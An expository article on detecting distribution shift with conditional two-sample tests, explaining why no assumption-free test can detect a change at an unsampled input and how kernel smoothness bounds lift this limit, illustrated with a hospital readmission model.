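# Detecting distribution shift at inputs never sampled: the limit on conditional tests and the assumptions that lift it

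## What it means to test for a change at an input never sampled

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or check a system and the data the system receives later. The usual statistical tool for detecting it is the two-sample test, which checks whether an earlier and a later sample differ by more than chance alone would produce. A conditional two-sample test checks only whether two data sources respond in the same way to the same input. The hardest case for such a test is an input that nobody has sampled, because any conclusion about it must be based on responses observed at other inputs.

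Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clinical teams monitor such a model by comparing patients from before its deployment with patients from after it. The hospital has data on 1,000 reference patients and 1,000 recent ones, including each patient's age, a kidney reading and whether the patient came back. Then a 34-year-old arrives with a very high kidney reading, and neither data set contains such a patient. Has the risk of return for a patient like this one changed since the reference period?

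The covariate x is the input at which one examines the response, here the pair (34 years, that reading). The conditional distribution at x is the distribution of the output given that the input is x, here the probability of return. A conditional shift is a change in the distribution of outputs given the input. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, with the response to each input unchanged. For example, older patients may start to arrive while patients of any given kind return as often as before. Dolin and colleagues call a conditional shift "concept drift", while Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, calls it "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift".

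An input x can be missing from the data because the sample happened not to include it, or because the source never produces inputs near it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines the support of an input distribution as the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. If x is in the support, more data will include inputs ever closer to it. With a continuous measurement such as a kidney reading, almost every exact value in the support is missing from any given sample. If x is outside the support, inputs from the same source will always stay at least some fixed distance from it, however much data is collected. The paper points out that the joint distribution of inputs and outputs then doesn't determine the conditional distribution at x, since changing the conditional distribution there wouldn't change the probability of anything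 observable.

So "a shift at x" has a meaning only if we assume that the response rule is defined for every input, sampled or not. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a rule. Chen and Xia measure a different quantity. They pair inputs from one source with nearby inputs from the other and average the difference in response over the pairs. This average is well defined even when the supports differ, but it covers only inputs that occur, so it doesn't answer the hospital's question about an input that never does.

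### How a change in inputs sets off a false alarm

The obvious test, which compares the two sets of (input, output) pairs, doesn't distinguish a shift in the inputs from a shift in the outputs given the inputs. For example, suppose the hospital's patients fall into two age bands, and 10% of the younger and 30% of the older patients return in both periods. If the share of younger patients falls from 80% to 40%, the test can detect a shift even though the return rate in each band is unchanged.

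| | Reference | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65, returned | 80 | 40 |
| Under 65, did not return | 720 | 360 |
| 65 and over, returned | 60 | 180 |
| 65 and over, did not return | 140 | 420 |

A chi-squared test on these four rows gives a statistic of 333, against a threshold of about 7.8 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The overall return rate has also risen from 14% to 22%, but the rate within each band has not changed. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the joint distributions are the same. The result is a false alarm only if it is taken to show that responses within a band have changed.

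Oda's monitor rests on an identity that separates the two effects. Let Z record which window a data point came from, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X).$$

The first term on the right measures the change in inputs, and the second measures the change in responses. A test on pairs is sensitive to the sum of the two terms. For the table above, the first term is about 0.086 and the second is exactly 0 (in natural-log units).

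Confusing the two can waste labels. In Oda's simulated streams where only the inputs changed, detectors that track a model's error rate still raised alarms, even those Oda had calibrated to raise none on unchanging data. Retraining after the alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 0.894 to 0.896.

One approach is to assume that the input distribution has not changed, as Dolin and colleagues do when they test for concept drift by comparing joint distributions. They acknowledge that standard two-sample tests cannot test conditional distributions directly. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, consider joint tests generally inapplicable when the two input distributions may differ. An auditor who chooses the inputs can ensure that the input distributions match. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether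 a commercial interface serves the language model it advertises by drawing prompts for both samples from the same distribution, so any difference beyond chance must lie in the completions. The result applies only to the prompts used, which numbered 25 at a time in their simulations.

### Level, power and the two errors

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data count strongly against it. For a monitor, the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. A type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. A type II error is failing to reject it when there is a change. The level, usually written α, is an upper bound on the probability of a type I error. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) gives the usual requirement that this bound hold uniformly, whatever the unchanged distribution is. Power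 is the probability that the test reports a change when there is one.

A test can achieve a given level without using the data. For example, a program that raises an alarm at random 5% of the time has level 5%, and its power against every possible change is also 5%. A test that uses the data should therefore at least have power above its level.

### Changed anywhere, or changed here

Most of the literature on conditional tests addresses a global question. Yan and Zhang, and Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, state the null hypothesis as

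$$H_0: P_X\{P^{(1)}(\cdot \mid X) = P^{(2)}(\cdot \mid X)\} = 1.$$

The null hypothesis is that, at a randomly drawn input, the two sources have the same conditional distribution with probability one. Both papers assume that the two input distributions share a support. Rejecting the null hypothesis then establishes that the responses differ somewhere, but not where. The null hypothesis can also be true when the response at x has changed completely, provided that inputs like x have probability zero.

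Yan and Zhang's test statistic gives little weight to rare inputs. It integrates the squared discrepancy between the two conditional distributions at x over all x, with weight $\{f^{(1)}(x) f^{(2)}(x)\}^2$, where $f^{(1)}$ and $f^{(2)}$ are the input densities in the two sources. If both densities in some region are a tenth of what they are elsewhere, a discrepancy there gets one ten-thousandth of the weight, and if either density is zero, it gets none. Yan and Zhang choose this weight for computational convenience and allow others, but those must also be zero outside the shared support.

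A still broader question is whether the system has changed at all. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as deciding whether a language model's parameters are identical at two times. Learning that the parameters changed would tell a user little about whether the output distribution changed for one particular prompt.

The pointwise question is whether the two conditional distributions, or their means, differ at a single input x. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) presents a test for whether the distributions at a fixed covariate value differ by more than a user-chosen threshold. The test can be applied at a value that does not appear in the data because it assumes a parametric formula for the conditional distribution, and data at any value help to estimate the formula's coefficients. This is an extrapolation assumption,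 meaning any assumption that relates the response at unsampled inputs to the response at sampled ones.

The choice of question also matters at inputs that are rare but still sampled. Massiani and colleagues simulated two sources that differed only in one region and varied how often data came from it. When data rarely came from that region, their pointwise test missed the difference less often than a global test that pools everything into one statistic, even though they gave the global test the true densities. Some data did come from the region, however, so the experiment does not cover the case of the 34-year-old.

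### The covariate rejection region and its guarantees

A pointwise test can be run at every input x. Massiani and colleagues call the set of inputs where the test rejects the null hypothesis the covariate rejection region. A perfect region would contain exactly the inputs where the two sources differ. The type I errors are the inputs inside the region where nothing has changed, and the type II errors are the inputs outside it where something has.

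Their definition of a guarantee uses a set S of inputs that the user cares about, a set N of times (counted in data points) at which the user may consult the test, and a prior set Θ, the class of conditional distributions over which the guarantee holds. Θ is fixed before the data are seen. A test has level α for S and N if, for every member of Θ, the probability that the type I error region overlaps S at any time in N is at most α. For the hospital, with α at 5%, the main choices are as follows.

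| Inputs covered | Times covered | Event with probability at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen in advance | One | A false alarm about this kind of patient in a single planned analysis |
| All jointly | One | A false alarm about any kind of patient in a single planned analysis |
| One, chosen in advance | All | A false alarm about this kind of patient, however often the hospital repeats the analysis |
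| All jointly | All | A false alarm about any kind of patient at any time |

The guarantees in these rows differ greatly. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each input, and errors are independent across inputs, a hospital that checks 100 inputs should expect five false alarms and has a more than 99% chance of at least one. Only the joint guarantee lets a reader trust the whole region, including the part that looks most alarming. False alarms also accumulate over time. Thirty independent daily analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 79% chance of producing at least one.

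In practice, the number of false alarms depends on the detector. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors of input changes for 30 simulated days on census data with no drift. The population stability index, an industry measure with a rule-of-thumb threshold and no stated significance level, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which has a significance level, raised alarms on an average of less than half a day at every batch size. The false alarms in this experiment thus came more from an uncalibrated threshold than from repeated testing.

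Repeatedly using one-time confidence intervals is unreliable when a change lies right at the decision threshold. In Oda's simulations of such changes, it led to a verdict in 63% of runs, and the verdicts split nearly evenly between the two possible actions. Intervals valid at all times gave no verdict in these cases, but they were slower on clear changes, by 20% in one of Oda's comparisons and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 in another.

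### Why "no change reported" is not evidence of no change at x

The guarantees in the table above all concern false alarms. A test can satisfy any of them at an unsampled input by never raising an alarm there, so a guaranteed level does not limit how often the test misses a change. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two inputs. All data come from $x_1$, none from $x_2$, and the prior set allows any response at $x_2$, whatever the response at $x_1$. A sensible test should then never reject the null hypothesis at $x_2$, so if the response there has changed, the probability of a type II error is 1. The hospital would always see "no change" at $x_2$, whether or not the response had changed, so the result is not evidence either way.

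The point holds in weaker form for ordinary tests. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, stress that a failure to reject gives no probabilistic guarantee of equality and may only reflect low power. As a remedy, they develop equivalence tests, in which the null hypothesis is that the two distributions differ by at least a margin θ. Rejecting it is evidence of similarity, with a controlled error rate. This works where there are data, but it too fails at $x_2$, because a difference larger than θ fits the observations as well as no difference does.

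A monitor can compute a version of the warning from Oda's identity. With two equally weighted windows, the left-hand side cannot exceed ln 2, so the response term is at most ln 2 minus the input term. When the windows barely overlap, the input term is close to ln 2, so the response term must be small no matter what happened to the responses. Once the input term passes 90% of ln 2, Oda's monitor therefore reports "incomparable" instead of an intact response. The 90% threshold is a design choice. The verdict covers whole windows rather than single inputs, and two windows can overlap heavily even if neither contains x.

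Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, though no formal test was involved. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added to the company's coding tool to make answers shorter. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing with no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. A separate bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and took more than a week to track down. Unlike Anthropic, which could go back and sample the inputs it had missed, the hospital cannot obtain more 34-year-olds with extreme kidney readings, so it needs some other basis for any conclusion about x.

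Testing for a change at an input never sampled requires some assumption, because Lee and colleagues proved that without assumptions no valid test for continuous inputs has power above its level. There are five main approaches to this problem. The first is to fix in advance a class of smooth functions to which the responses must belong, as Massiani and colleagues' kernel test does. The second is to assume only a shape, such as a limit on the slope or a response that never falls as the input rises. The third is to estimate the smoothness from the data instead of guessing it beforehand. The fourth is to give up the pointwise question and test averages, groups or randomised comparisons, for which the data suffice. The fifth is to have a monitor flag unfamiliar inputs and decline to judge them.

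## Why a test with no assumptions cannot detect such a change

Let x be an input that is never sampled, such as the hospital's 34-year-old with the very high kidney reading, and consider two possible worlds. In the first, a patient with input x returns with probability 20% in both periods. In the second, that probability rises from 20% in the reference period to 60% in the recent one. The two worlds agree at every other input. Since neither data set contains a patient with input x, any given pair of data sets is equally probable in both worlds.

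A test is a rule that maps data to a verdict, perhaps with the help of a random number, so it must reject equally often in both worlds. Write $P_0$ for probabilities in the first world and $P_1$ for probabilities in the second. Then

$$P_1(\text{reject at } x) = P_0(\text{reject at } x) \le \alpha.$$

The inequality holds because the test has level α and the null hypothesis at x is true in the first world. The left-hand side is the test's power in the second world. A test with a 5% level therefore detects the jump from 20% to 60% with probability at most 5%, which a program could match by raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

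The argument requires only that the prior set contain both worlds. It does in the two-input example of Massiani and colleagues, where no data come from $x_2$. Allowing random alarms there lowers the probability of a type II error only from 1 to 1 − α. They point out that a low type II error away from the samples can come only from the prior set. If the prior set allowed a change at $x_2$ only alongside an equal change at $x_1$, it would exclude the second world, and data from $x_1$ would be evidence about $x_2$.

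The argument still holds if the test collects more data at other inputs or chooses each input based on earlier results, as long as it never samples x.

### An input in the middle of the data

With a continuous input, a similar argument works even when x lies well inside the support. Suppose the recent return rate has risen smoothly over a wide range of inputs around x. We then alter this world only within a small radius of x, bending the recent return rate back so that it equals the reference rate at x. The null hypothesis at x is true in the altered world, so the test rejects it in that world with probability at most α.

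The altered and unaltered worlds can produce different data only if a recent patient falls within the radius. If the radius includes one patient in 100,000, the chance that at least one of the hospital's 1,000 recent patients falls within it is about 1%, so a test with a 5% level has power of at most about 6%. If it includes one patient in a million, the limit is about 5.1%. We can make the radius as small as we like, so the power cannot exceed 5%.

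Requiring the response to be continuous does not rule out the altered world, because the response there is continuous too. Only a limit on how sharply the response can bend would rule it out. A related impossibility holds for prediction sets that must be reliable at each input, a topic that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) covers at length.

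### A change at every input

Making the responses agree near one x is not enough to satisfy the global null hypothesis, which requires them to agree at almost every input. The responses would still differ at other inputs, and the data sets contain many patients with those inputs. If the return rate has risen from 10% to 30% at every kidney reading, one would expect to detect the rise with 2,000 records.

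Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that a test with no assumptions cannot detect a change in how the output depends on the input, unless it gives up its guarantee against false alarms for some distributions. Their theorem concerns conditional independence. Let X be the input, Y the output and Z a label for the period a record comes from. The response is the same in both periods exactly when Y and Z are independent given X, that is, when the period gives no further information about the output once the input is known.

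The theorem covers any sample size, any level α between 0 and 1, and any test, randomised or not. Suppose X is continuous and the test rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in which Y and Z are independent given X. Then it also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in which they are dependent given X. The test therefore detects a change with probability at most α, whether the change is a jump from 10% to 11% or from 1% to 99% at every reading.

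Testing unconditional independence is much easier. A permutation test shuffles the period labels many times and checks whether the real labels give a more extreme statistic than the shuffled ones. Under independence every shuffle is equally likely, so the test has its stated level for any distribution. A permutation test of conditional independence keeps that guarantee only if it shuffles labels among records with the same input, and no two records share an input when the input is continuous.

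A test of ordinary independence can therefore keep its level for every null distribution, though it must have low power against some alternatives. When testing conditional independence, as Shah and Peters stress, the tester has to restrict the null distributions to have any power at all.

### Hiding the output in the late digits of the input

The proof constructs a world in which nothing has changed but the data look as though something has. Suppose the return rate at every reading is 10% in the reference period and 30% in the recent one. The proof writes each reading to many decimals, keeps the first six, and replaces the seventh with a random digit from 0 to 4 if the patient did not return, or from 5 to 9 if the patient did.

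| Period | Outcome | Reading in the world with a change | Reading in the coded world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Did not return | 3.2749186 | 3.2749182 |
| Reference | Returned | 4.0183350 | 4.0183357 |
| Recent | Returned | 3.2751924 | 3.2751928 |
| Recent | Did not return | 5.6120479 | 5.6120473 |

No reading has moved by as much as a millionth. In the coded world, the exact reading determines the outcome. In both periods, patients whose seventh decimal is 5 or more always return and the others never do. The response to each input is therefore unchanged, and the null hypothesis is true. The inputs have changed, because the share of readings with a high seventh decimal has risen from 10% to 30%. This is covariate shift, like the shift between age bands in the hospital's table, but with bands too fine for anyone to notice.

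A test that uses only the first six decimals receives the same data in both worlds, so it rejects with the same probability in both. That probability is at most α because the coded world satisfies the null hypothesis. A test could also check whether the seventh decimal predicts the outcome, but then the code could be in the eighth. The level has to hold for a code at any depth, so a test that searches down to some digit and then declares a change can raise a false alarm when the code is one digit further down.

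The argument so far does not cover tests that depend on infinitely many digits at once, or outputs with more than two values. Shah and Peters handle both cases with binary digits, as follows.

1. Suppose that a test has level α but rejects with probability β, greater than α, under some distribution Q with a real change. Its rejection region is the set of all data sets at which it rejects.
2. Approximate the rejection region by a finite collection of boxes. Unlike the region itself, the boxes have a limited resolution. Unless a data set lies very close to the edge of a box, a small enough nudge to its numbers cannot move it in or out.
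3. Cut off the variables' binary expansions far enough down that the change is smaller than this nudge. Then append the digits of the output to those of the input, so that the input determines the truncated output.
4. Add random noise below the last digit in use. The noise gives the new distribution a density, as the theorem requires, and is too small to disturb the code.
5. Make sure that the new data rarely land where the boxes and the true rejection region disagree. This is the hard step, because a coded distribution packs its probability into thin sets, which might lie exactly there. Shah and Peters therefore build a huge number of different codes whose thin sets barely overlap, and show by averaging that at least one of them mostly avoids the places of disagreement.
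6. Add up the errors. If each unit of error is one seventh of β − α, the total comes to less than seven units. The test therefore rejects with probability above α under a distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, which contradicts its level.

One fair objection to applying the theorem to a hospital is that nobody believes the seventh decimal of a kidney reading indicates whether a patient will return. But this objection assumes that return rates do not jump between 0 and 100% over a millionth of a unit. A tester who makes that assumption has already restricted the null distributions, and the open question is how strong the restriction has to be.

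### From random to fixed sample sizes

Shah and Peters note that their theorem covers the comparison of two conditional distributions, with one variable as the label. But they assume that the labelled records are independent draws from a single distribution, so the number of records from each period is random. The hospital fixed its sample sizes at 1,000 records from each period. Lee and colleagues extended the theorem to fixed sample sizes by turning any test with fixed sample sizes into one for random sample sizes.

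Suppose the original test uses $n_1$ records from the first period and $n_2$ from the second. Draw N labelled records, where N is at least twice $n_1 + n_2$ and each record comes from the first period with probability $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. If the draw includes at least that many from each period, run the original test on the first $n_1$ and the first $n_2$ of them, respectively. Otherwise, accept the null hypothesis.

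The new procedure has level α, because it rejects only when the original test does. By the theorem of Shah and Peters, its power is at most α. Its power falls short of the original test's only because it sometimes draws too few records from one period. If $\varepsilon_N$ bounds the probability of that, the original test has power of at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\varepsilon_N}.$$

For two samples of 1,000, Lee and colleagues' bound gives $\varepsilon_N = 8/N$. With N = 4,000, a test at the 5% level has power of at most 5.01%. N does not correspond to any real data, so we can make it as large as we like, and the upper limit on power is therefore exactly 5%.

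The theorem holds even when the two periods' inputs have the same support, so it does not depend on gaps in the data. The inputs have the same support in the coded world, where both kinds of seventh decimal occur in both periods.

### Large differences that no test can detect

The null hypothesis and the alternative are far apart here, so the test does not fail for the common reason that they are nearly the same. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In the example above, the event that the seventh decimal agrees with the outcome has probability 1 in the coded world and about 1/2 in the world with a change, so the distance is at least about 1/2. Anyone who knew which digit to check could tell the worlds apart with 20 records, since all 20 would agree by chance only about once in a million.

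Shah and Peters give an example of an alternative that is at least 1/24 away in total variation from every null distribution confined to the same range of values. In the notation used here, the input X is uniform between −1 and 1 and has no influence on Y or Z. The pair (Y, Z) is spread evenly over the two squares $(0,1)^2$ and $(-1,0)^2$, so Y and Z always have the same sign.

The proof uses one test function. Take any null distribution P, let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the means of Y and Z given X = x under P, and define

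$$\psi = \{Y - f(X)\}\{Z - g(X)\}.$$

ψ has mean zero under P because Y and Z are independent given X. Let δ be the distance between P and the example distribution. If δ is small, bounded quantities have nearly equal means under the two distributions, and Shah and Peters use this to show that the mean of ψ under the example distribution is at least 1/2 − 4δ. Since ψ lies between −4 and 4, its means under the two distributions differ by at most 8δ. Hence 1/2 − 4δ ≤ 8δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/24.

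A test can fail against such a distant alternative because it must keep its false alarm rate low under every null distribution, and mixtures of these distributions can look like the alternative. To build such a mixture, we can divide the range of readings into tiny cells and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether its upper half means "returned" and its lower half "did not return", or the reverse. Every set of coin tosses gives a null distribution. But to someone who does not know how the coins landed, a single record from a cell looks just as it would if there had been a change, because the patient's position within the cell is random. Only a second record from the same cell could reveal the difference.

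If readings are spread evenly between 1 and 10 and the cells are $10^{-10}$ wide, the chance that any two of 2,000 records share a cell is about 1 in 45,000. Averaged over the coin tosses, the test's false-alarm rate is therefore within about 0.002 percentage points of its power. If the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every code, its average is too, so the power is at most about 5.002%. This limit approaches 5% as the cells get narrower.

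An older impossibility result does depend on the distributions being close. In 1956 Bahadur and Savage proved that no valid test of whether a distribution has mean zero can have power above its level, and Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, notes that this holds even among distributions with finite variance. For example, suppose one quantity always equals 1, and another equals 1 except with probability one in a million, when it equals −999,999. The second has mean zero, but 1,000 draws from each will be identical 99.9% of the time. A known bound on the values would exclude the rare extreme value and make the mean testable. Such a bound does not help a conditional test, because the theorem of Shah and Peters holds however narrow the variables' range is.

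| Problem | How a null distribution imitates the change | Distance between the two, for one record | What would exclude the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at an input never sampled | It differs only at x | 0 | A link between x and sampled inputs |
| Mean of an unbounded quantity | It adds an extreme value with tiny probability | As small as one likes | A bound on the values |
| Response at all continuous inputs | It codes the output into late digits of the input | At least 1/24 in the example of Shah and Peters | A bound on how fast the response varies |

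### Discrete inputs and other exceptions

The theorem requires a continuous input. Shah and Peters note that if the input takes only a few values, one can split the data by value and run an ordinary independence test within each group. Sutherland proves that this works for any countable set of values, even if the tester does not know the values in advance. The procedure numbers the groups in the order their values first appear and tests group i at level $\alpha/2^i$, so the levels add up to at most α. With probability one, it makes only finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate.

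Hospital records are discrete, since ages come in whole years and laboratories round their readings, but this exception helps the hospital little. Sixty ages and 100 possible readings make 6,000 combinations, so a data set of 2,000 patients has only one patient for every three combinations. In Sutherland's construction, a group with a single record never leads to a rejection, and the tenth group already has a level of only 0.005%. The test is guaranteed to be right eventually about combinations that keep occurring, but there is no guarantee of when. A combination that never occurs forms no group, so the argument about two worlds still applies to it.

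Rounding a continuous reading also changes the question being tested. In the coded world, the return rate among patients whose readings share the same first six decimals rises from 10% to 30%, although the rate at each exact reading stays constant. A test on rounded readings that rejects is therefore correct about the rounded readings, but its result does not hold for the exact ones. Grouping inputs into bins changes the question in the same way.

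The coding trick also requires a shift in the inputs, because high seventh decimals must become more common. If the input distributions match, which an auditor can ensure, the trick is impossible and a permutation test on whole records is valid. More generally, the theorem does not apply if the tester knows, for each input, the probability that a record comes from each period.

Shah and Peters propose replacing an assumption about the whole joint distribution with one that is easier to judge. Their generalised covariance measure tests whether the errors from predicting the output from the input are correlated with the errors from predicting the period label from the input. The main condition is that the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. For a single input variable, this is possible even if we know only that the two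 regression functions have bounded slopes.

However, the test responds only to an average, so a rise in the return rate for some inputs can cancel a fall for others. The coded world violates the condition on prediction errors because no regression on 2,000 records would detect that the seventh decimal matters.

### Asking only for a correct level in the long run

So far, the level has bounded the false-alarm rate at a given sample size. Many practical tests control this rate only as the sample grows. A test has uniformly asymptotic level α if its worst false-alarm rate over all null distributions eventually falls to α or below. It has pointwise asymptotic level α if this happens for each null distribution separately, however long it takes. A test with only pointwise asymptotic level can therefore have a false-alarm rate far above α for some null distribution at every sample size, as long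 as no single distribution keeps the rate that high as the sample grows.

Shah and Peters show that a test with uniform asymptotic level α still has no asymptotic power above α against any alternative. Requiring only pointwise asymptotic level α does allow a useful test of a mean. Among distributions with finite variance, the classical t-test meets this requirement, and its power tends to 1 whenever the mean is not zero. This is compatible with the result of Bahadur and Savage, which concerns the uniform version.

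Whether conditional tests could do the same remained open until September 2026. Two papers, by Zhang and colleagues in 2011 and by Györfi and Walk in 2012, had made claims that implied such a test exists. Sutherland reports that both arguments were wrong, and that one of the 2011 paper's authors acknowledged the gap when asked. Sutherland then proved that no such test exists. If a test has pointwise asymptotic level α, then for every ε > 0 there is an alternative against which its power stays below α + ε once the sample is large enough.

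The proof starts from a variant of the digit code that divides the range of readings into narrow stripes. In every odd stripe, 75% of the records are recent and 75% of the patients return. In every even stripe, both figures are 25%. Within a stripe, the return rate is the same in both periods, so the null hypothesis is true. But recent patients come mostly from the odd stripes, so overall 62.5% of recent patients return, against 37.5% of reference patients. For any fixed test and sample size, as the stripes become narrower, the probability of rejection approaches what it would be under a real change, with return rates of 62.5% and 37.5% at every input. The total variation distance between the striped distribution and the one with the real change stays at 1/4 however narrow the stripes become.

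One set of stripes makes a test reject too often at one sample size. To violate a pointwise level, a single null distribution has to do this at ever larger sample sizes. Sutherland builds such a distribution in stages, assuming that the test's long-run power is at least ρ against every alternative. The construction starts with a real change in one slab of the input range that holds a small share of the data. By assumption, at some sample size the test rejects with probability close to ρ. Sutherland then replaces the real change with stripes so narrow that the probability of rejection at this sample size barely changes.

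The construction then repeats this step in the next slab, which gets so small a share of the data that a sample of the earlier size would rarely include a point from it. After infinitely many stages, every slab contains only stripes, so the null hypothesis is true everywhere. Yet the test rejects with probability close to ρ at infinitely many sample sizes. If the test has pointwise level α, ρ can therefore be at most α.

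Sutherland states the theorem for three continuous variables. But the stripe construction depends only on which half of their ranges the output and the label fall in, so it also works for a yes-or-no outcome and a two-valued period label.

This conclusion is weaker than the one for a fixed sample size, and Sutherland shows that it has to be. There is a measure Δ of conditional dependence, between 0 and 1, that equals 0 exactly when the null hypothesis is true, and an estimate $\hat\Delta$ that converges to it under every distribution. Choose a threshold δ and raise an alarm with probability

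$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\min\{1, \hat\Delta/\delta\}.$$

In the long run, the false-alarm rate is α if nothing has changed, and the power is above α for every change, though the margin can be arbitrarily small. With α at 5% and δ at 0.1, the long-run power is 100% for any change with Δ of at least 0.1, 24% for Δ = 0.02, and about 6% for Δ = 0.001. Letting δ shrink as the sample grows would bring the long-run power to 100% for every change. But by Sutherland's theorem, there would then be a single null distribution under which the false-alarm rate comes arbitrarily close to 100% at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

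A hospital with 2,000 records could not rely on this test's 5% false-alarm rate. If the test has more than 5% power against some change at that sample size, then by Shah and Peters's theorem its false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for some null distribution at the same size. The weaker guarantee also doesn't help with the 34-year-old, because the worlds that differ only at x give the same data at every sample size, so the long-run power at x is still at most α.

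Sutherland also shows that a mild smoothness assumption does not solve the problem. The theorem holds even if the test has to keep its level only for null distributions with a continuous density and a response that varies continuously with the input, and all the alternatives have perfectly smooth densities. Each of these null distributions has some limit on how fast its response varies, but no single limit covers them all, and the stripes in the proof are chosen after the test is fixed. To exclude the stripes, the tester has to set a numerical limit in advance.

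## First view: fix a class of smooth functions in advance

*Kernel Conditional Tests From Learning-Theoretic Bounds* (Massiani et al., NeurIPS 2025) limits in advance how sharply the response can bend by setting an upper bound on a measure of the response's size and roughness. The paper shows how to build a test from any learning method that has a confidence bound, meaning a computed limit on the learned function's error at each input. The test covers unsampled inputs because the confidence bound does.

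### Kernels and the RKHS norm

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale that the tester chooses. The kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are ℓ apart and 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. The hospital would also have to decide how to measure distance, for example how many years of age count as much as one unit of the kidney reading.

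Each kernel defines a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its simplest members are weighted sums of bumps, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x, x_i)$, and the others are limits of such sums. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the standard formula for the inner product of two such sums, from which the RKHS norm of one sum follows:

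$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).$$

A single bump of height 1 therefore has norm 1. Tall functions have large norms, and so do functions that change quickly. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, explain this with an inequality that, for the Gaussian kernel, becomes

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\| \sqrt{2 - 2k(x,x')}.$$

A function with norm 1 can thus change by at most 0.1 between inputs that are 0.1ℓ apart. A function that equals 1 at one input and 0 at another has a norm of at least 1.26 if the inputs are ℓ apart, and at least 10 if they are 0.1ℓ apart. In the coded world of the previous section, return rates jump between 0 and 100% within a millionth of a unit. If ℓ is one unit, such a response has a norm of at least a million.

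Other kernels penalise roughness differently. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) uses the kernel min(x, x′) for inputs between 0 and 1. The functions in its space equal 0 at x = 0, and their squared norm is the integral of the squared slope, $\int_0^1 f'(z)^2\,dz$. A response that rises evenly from 0 to 0.4 has norm 0.4 if the rise is spread over the whole range, and norm 4 if it happens within a hundredth of the range. If the norm is at most S, the response can change by at most $S\sqrt{|x - x'|}$ between two inputs, so data at x′ limit the possible responses at x.

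### From a source condition to a prior set

In learning theory, a source condition says how smooth the target function is relative to a chosen kernel. We can write the target as a sum of basic patterns, $f = \sum_j a_j e_j$, where the kernel and the input distribution determine the patterns $e_j$ and give each one a weight $\mu_j$. Rough patterns have small weights. A source condition of order r requires that

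$$\sum_j \frac{a_j^2}{\mu_j^{2r}} \le R^2$$

for some number R. Since the rough patterns have small weights, the target can contain only a little of them, and a larger r allows even less. When r = 1/2, the sum is the squared RKHS norm. This case suits a pointwise test because the norm doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

Massiani and colleagues use this case to define their prior set. A conditional distribution belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

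- Its mean, as a function of the input, has an RKHS norm of at most S. (From here on, S is this bound and no longer a set of inputs.)
- Its noise is sub-Gaussian with constant ρ, meaning roughly that outputs stray from their mean no more wildly than under a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as return to hospital, ρ = 1/2 always works, so only S is left to choose. The prior set limits each period's response separately and does not restrict how the two responses relate. The data from each period then narrow down what that period's response can be at x.

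The bound S on the norm is essential because membership of an RKHS alone excludes too little. Shah and Peters call membership a rather weak condition, noting that for a single input between 0 and 1 with bounded density, any response with a bounded slope meets it for a suitable kernel. On a bounded range of inputs, the Gaussian kernel's space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. These include near-copies of the response that limited every test in the previous section, the one that bends back to the reference rate just at x. The bound excludes the near-copies with the sharpest bends.

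The choice of kernel can also exclude responses unintentionally. For example, the Gaussian kernel's space contains no constant function other than zero, so a return rate of exactly 20% at every reading lies outside the prior set for every S. Adding a constant to the kernel fixes this.

### Two confidence bounds make a test

Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the true mean responses in the two periods, and let $\hat f_1(x)$ and $\hat f_2(x)$ be estimates learned from each period's data. Suppose that each estimate has a confidence bound $B_i(x)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta_i$,

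$$|\hat f_i(x) - m_i(x)| \le B_i(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis at x when

$$|\hat f_1(x) - \hat f_2(x)| > B_1(x) + B_2(x).$$

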